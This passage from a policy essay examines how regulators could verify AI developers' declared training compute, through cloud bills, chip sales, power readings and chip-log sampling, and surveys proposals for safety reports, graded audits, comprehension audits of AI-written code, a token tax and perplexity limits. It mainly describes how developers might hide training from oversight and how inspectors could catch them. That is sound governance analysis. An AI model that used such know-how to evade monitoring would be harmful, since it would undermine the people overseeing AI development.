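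|---|---|---|---|
| Training the released model | 6 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted |
| Training versions that the company abandoned | 2 × 10^25 | Left out | Counted |
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | Left out | Counted |
| Generating artificial training data | 1 × 10^25 | Left out | Counted |
| Testing whether the model would help make biological weapons | 0.5 × 10^25 | Left out | Left out |
| Another company's training of an open model that this company downloaded | 3 × 10^25 | Left out | Left out |
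| Total | | 6 × 10^25 | 14 × 10^25 |

With a threshold of 10^26, the company would have to file on the second count but not the first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended a narrow count that covers only end-to-end training and leaves out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers move much of a project into exempt activities. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending less than $6 million on its V3 model, a figure that left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that V3 had learned from.

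The broader count has gaps too. If the company in the example had released its teacher model for free a year before starting work on the small model, the teacher would count as a free resource and the total would fall to 9 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so, but that wouldn't include a year-old teacher. The exemption for safety work is also open to abuse, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. Developers would have to justify each exemption in the itemised report.

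Separate thresholds for cost and compute make it harder for a developer to stay below both. A developer that pays people to write training data spends money but uses no compute, while one that generates the data by machine uses a lot of compute at low cost.

### What a compute total says about risk

Training compute is a practical basis for deciding which models officials should look at, but it does not show what a developer has done to make a model safe. Two models trained with 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP would have the same entry on a form even if only one refused to help with a cyberattack.

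*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing AI models, using a compute threshold to decide which ones need a licence. It lists five main obstacles to the scheme, one of which is that the threshold may fail to separate safe models from dangerous ones. If it does fail, a regulator could verify every figure it receives and still be examining the wrong models.

### Four records to compare it with

A regulator could compare declared compute with records from four other sources.

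| Record | Declared fact it tests | Who could supply it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and usage data | How much compute a developer rented, and whether it was mainly for training | The cloud provider | Work on chips the developer owns |
| Chip sales | How many chips the developer has | Chip makers and distributors | What the chips did |
| Electricity use | How heavily a data centre ran | The power company, or sensors that the regulator trusts | In a monthly total, what kind of work it was |
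| Chip logs | Which jobs ran on a chip | The chip, if its owner can't alter the logs | Chips the regulator doesn't know about |

Cloud bills are the closest equivalent to an employer's report of wages. Providers charge by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that chip-hours can be converted into operations. Suppose the company in the example rented 20,000 chips for 87 days for its final training run, or about 42 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the software achieves 40% of that speed, the run used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, as declared. But the bill doesn't show what percentage the software achieved, and the total would be 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% and 7.5 × 10^25 at 50%.

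The bill is more useful for finding work that the developer left out. At the same speed, all the work the company did itself would take about 100 million chip-hours. An official who compared that figure with a declaration covering only the final run could ask what the other 58 million chip-hours were for.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers can probably use technical data they already collect to distinguish large-scale training from other work, without reading a customer's code. These data do not show what text a model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

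An independent compute provider has little reason to understate a customer's use, since it would lose revenue. But many leading AI companies own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, and a cloud division is not independent of an AI laboratory in the same group. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own compute. This would give the regulator a record, but not an independent one. Customers can also divide their work among several providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government.

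Chip sales records can help check declarations of the chips that developers own. If manufacturers' records show that a company bought 50,000 chips but it declares only 42,000, it has to account for the other 8,000. At the speed in the example, those 8,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a year.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider tracking chips from the factory more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, each of which may look ordinary. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Later chips might report their own location by timing signals exchanged with servers in known places. Someone who extracted a chip's secret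 digital key could fake its location, so these chips would need better protection than chips have now.

Electricity use is a check on whether a data centre was as busy as its owner declared. If each of the 20,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, an 87-day run takes about 58,000 megawatt-hours. A power company would notice that much electricity going to a building declared idle. It wouldn't notice if the owner trained a model on chips declared to be answering customers' questions, because the monthly totals could be almost the same.

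Faster power measurements might distinguish training from customer work. Training repeats the same step, so its power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre that secretly replaces customer work with training, and examines whether this rhythm would show in the power supply. In one illustration, the rhythm repeats about once a second. The paper takes its training figures from earlier research but assumes the pattern for customer work, so training and customer work may be harder to tell apart in real data centres. The operator also controls some of the equipment between the chips and the meter.

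### Shavit's sample of chips

Shavit (2023) proposes a three-part plan based on the last of the four records, the chip's own log. The plan is the most complete attempt to apply arms control methods to AI training, and much of the later research builds on it.

First, software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a trace of the model it was working on. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which change during training, so a trace from one moment can identify the training run. Second, the developer would keep a record of every large training run, with enough detail for an inspector to confirm how it produced those weights. Third, the authorities would track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

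An inspector would choose chips at random from the list, read their traces and look for each trace in the developer's records. If a trace matched no declared run, the chip had done undeclared work. If it did match, the inspector could test the record by repeating a short stretch of the training, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. Starting from one set of saved weights and using the declared data, the inspector should get nearly the same weights as the developer's next saved set.

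The sampling arithmetic for chips is the same as for cans of plutonium. If 1% of the listed chips ran an undeclared job, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of them is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one. This holds whether the list has 100,000 chips or a million. If the job used only 0.1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would catch it about 26% of the time, and the inspector would need to sample about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

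The example assumes that every chip in the job kept a usable trace, but Shavit's formula also covers chips that did not. If half of the job's chips had no usable trace, a sample of 300 would have a 78% chance of success.

The sample size a regulator needs depends on how quickly a cheating developer wants to finish. At the speed used above, 1% of a list of 100,000 chips, or 1,000 chips, would take about eight years to perform 10^26 operations. To finish within a year, the developer would need about 8,000 chips, and an inspector could detect that job with 95% probability by checking only 36 chips. Detecting a year-long undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would require a sample of about 370.

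Sampling chips from a declared list can't reveal a computing job run on chips missing from that list, just as sampling at declared nuclear sites can't find plutonium in an undeclared building. The chip sale records therefore matter more to Shavit's plan than the number of chips an inspector checks.

### What researchers have built since

Repeating part of a training run is one of the politically harder steps, because the developer has to reveal its most valuable secrets (its data, code and weights) to whoever repeats the run. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". They also found that the great majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, and that working out what a chip is doing from its power use would probably be difficult if a government was trying to hide it.

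They were more hopeful about a simple physical limit on communication between groups of chips. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires much less. If inspectors let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but only slowly with the outside, each group could still serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building and its cables but not to the company's code. The limit would prevent forbidden runs rather than detect them, so it suits a treaty that bans large training runs better than a law that only requires companies to report them.

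In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem much as nuclear inspectors do. Verifiers have to check that declared work happened as described and followed the rules. They also have to look for undeclared work on known chips and for chips that nobody declared. A cheating developer will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false training records but only 20% of hidden data centres, the developer will hide a data centre and face a 20% risk of being caught. Better tests of the training records would not change that risk.

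The report describes six ways of doing these checks. The three technical ones are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and power sensors. Baker and colleagues think each of the six could eventually provide separate evidence of compliance, but they expect that governments could get around the technical ones until research advances. Current chip security, for example, can probably be hacked. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

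Work on the devices has begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an NVIDIA H200, a chip common in AI data centres. Testing one type of chip with sensors attached falls far short of monitoring a building full of chips whose owner is uncooperative, but it replaces some assumptions in earlier work with measurements.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a device that would record a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The device would make it harder to remove a model from the building after an undeclared training run, though it would not directly stop the run. It would have to cover every outside connection, since a single unmonitored cable would defeat it.

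Much of this may be more than a country needs for domestic regulation. These designs are meant to catch cheating by a government with its own spies and engineers. A national regulator can demand a company's invoices, question its staff under oath and prosecute false statements. Cloud bills, chip sales records and a few visits would probably expose most large omissions.

### Reports of test results and near misses

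*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers confidentially report what a model can do, what stops people from misusing it and how the company uses it internally. Even a perfect compute record would not show these things. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

Only the government would receive details of current and planned training runs, because competitors could exploit them. Information about test results, incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that also report. A company that found a new way to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks could then warn others about the problem it had solved. The two kinds of information overlap, because a description of how a company controls a model may also reveal how it made the model more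 capable.

The proposal by Kolt and colleagues covers cybersecurity incidents and "near misses", in which harm could have happened but did not. It would therefore have covered OpenAI's break-in to the Australian Medicare portal, which California's law probably did not cover. They suggest that national security experts who read a worrying report could ask for more tests, but they set no rule for when this should happen, so an agency could collect reports for years without examining any model.

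*Certified Safe* would require any developer planning a training run above a compute threshold to apply for permission. The application would describe the model, the timetable and how the developer expected the model's abilities to develop. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after it had passed these experiments. The plan follows the way American aviation authorities certify new types of aircraft, and treats the filing as a licence application.

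The proposal is weakest for models that the developer never releases. A company could train a model with permission and use it internally before the experiments were finished. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this risk and recommends better tracking of compute, which could at least reveal that a model is running. Officials would then need access to the company to learn what the model was doing.

### How much an auditor can see

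Outside audits already exist, but they range from a week with a public model to months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell how much to rely on an audit.

AAL-1 is a limited check of a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. It matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

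The levels help in interpreting the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. An auditor who sees only the documents a company hands over can confirm that they are consistent with each other, but consistent documents can still be false. To find out whether a safeguard works, the auditor has to test it on the model that staff use.

An audit also goes out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models. The proposal would have auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and automatically withdraw the conclusion when those assumptions no longer hold. They would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as how managers make safety decisions, and return after a major release or serious incident. An incident report could therefore prompt an inspection if the auditor receives it, just as a sudden change in a bank's figures prompts one.

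### Examining the researchers

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes examining people, whereas auditors usually examine documents and systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. If the staff who approve that code don't understand it, a company's statement that humans review its research is technically true but gives little assurance.

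An auditor would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before telling the team responsible. The team would then have to explain the work in a meeting, without using AI to answer. At least one member would need to understand each important part of the design thoroughly. Nobody would have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since no one in the industry fully understands that. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem.

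Auditors would choose some of the work for its importance, or because internal measures suggested that no human had looked at it closely, and choose the rest at random. After studying work chosen by judgement, they could decide that it needed no meeting, but they would have to go ahead with every audit chosen at random. That rule is good because auditors could otherwise bias the random sample by dropping cases that looked safe.

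Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They conclude that 17 audits a quarter would give good protection against a widespread loss of understanding, in which 25% of the work would fail. But a company where only 5% would fail has a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits, so finding one does little to distinguish a serious problem from a minor one. If one of the 17 fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 29%. The auditors would learn more by counting failures over several quarters.

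There is also no evidence yet that the audits would make AI research safer. People can understand a piece of code and still miss a flaw in it, and a team that expects to be examined may rehearse its answers. The plan tries to limit rehearsal by giving teams little time to prepare and asking what they understood when they approved the work.

### Borrowing from the tax office

The proposal closest to the tax systems described earlier comes from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026). In *Position*, a paper for machine-learning researchers, they want governments to consider taxing AI use in case automation reduces the revenue from taxes on wages. The tax would apply to tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Companies often charge by the token. At a 10% rate, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 a customer paid for tokens.

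The company would have a reason to underreport its tokens, so the plan includes three checks. First, the cloud provider running the model would compare the reported number with its own logs. If the provider could not verify the number, the authorities would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model and its software.

Suppose a company reports that its model produced 500 billion tokens in a billion answers, an average of 500 per answer, while similar models average 800. At a price of $10 per million tokens and a 10% rate, it would owe $500,000 based on its own figures and $800,000 based on the 800-token average. A company whose model actually averaged 1,200 tokens would have a reason to report 800, just as Italian firms reported revenue right at the published threshold. A company with an unusually concise model would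 pay too much unless it agreed to the full audit.

The first check is difficult because the same sentence can be divided into tokens in several ways, and many models produce long hidden reasoning that neither the customer nor an outside auditor sees. Irwin and colleagues concede that neither the comparison with logs nor the standard rate is ready, so for now every disputed figure would require the full audit. Companies that run open models on their own computers would have no cloud provider to report on them.

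Customers' invoices would probably be a weak alternative check. They could expose a company that overcharges customers and underreports to the government, because the two records would conflict. But the tax would apply only to final consumption, not to tokens that one business sells to another, so most taxed customers would be people with no tax reason to keep or report an invoice. The Italian and Ecuadorian checks were also weakest for such customers.

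### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by how well they predict text instead of by how much compute went into them. AI companies begin by training a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. Perplexity measures how badly it does. Pachocki gave the figures as logarithms. If the model gave the correct token a probability p_i at each of n places in a test text, then:

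Log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + ... + ln p_n) ÷ n

A lower number means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a test drawn from OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A more recent model reached 0.76 and began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the more recent model about 47%. OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70.

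Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it stays the same if a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, while declared compute falls by half. An outsider with access to the model could also measure perplexity without reconstructing months of training.

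A regulator would have difficulty comparing two companies because, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains, each divides text into tokens differently and trains on different data. A test based on OpenAI's private code will favour models that have learned from similar code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI has said the companies' scores are not directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind note that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

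Another problem is that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, which Pachocki acknowledges in his own post, according to The Vanguard USA. Hindustan Times notes that perplexity may also fail to reflect large gains from the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. A company could stop just short of the limit and then make its model much more capable in these ways, much as Ecuadorian companies corrected their revenue and raised their costs.

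This is a strong reason not to make perplexity the only limit, but it matters less if companies report perplexity alongside other measures. A regulator that also knew how much compute a company had spent on reinforcement learning, and how the model performed on tests the company hadn't seen, would notice if the company shifted effort from one area to another. Someone other than the developers would have to write the text used to measure perplexity and keep it secret, since a model can score well on any text it has already learned.

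### The filing's part in each proposal

The proposals differ in whether a filing would lead to an inspection.

| Proposal | What the filing does |
|---|---|
| Itemised compute reports (Casper and colleagues) | Adds disclosure, in a form that auditors can check |
| Customer identification by cloud providers (Egan and Heim) | Names high-risk customers, whom officials can then investigate |
| Sampling chips (Shavit) | Supplies the records that inspectors test, but chance selects the chips |
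| Confidential safety reports (Kolt and colleagues) | Adds disclosure, and may lead officials to ask for more tests |
| Licensing (*Certified Safe*) | Starts a review of every model above the threshold |
| Graded audits (Brundage and colleagues) | Has no fixed part, though a reported incident could bring auditors back |
| Comprehension audits (Bodkin and colleagues) | Plays no part, because auditors use data from inside the company |
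| Token tax (Irwin and colleagues) | Selects for deeper checks the figures that the cloud provider can't verify |
| Perplexity limits (Pachocki) | Adds disclosure, and shows when a company has reached a limit |

Only the token tax has a set procedure for moving from a doubtful figure to a closer inspection, and its first two steps don't work yet. A regulator could build a simpler procedure for compute from existing records. It would compare each developer's itemised total with the chip-hours its cloud providers billed and the number of chips it bought. Inspectors would start with the largest difference that a developer could not explain.
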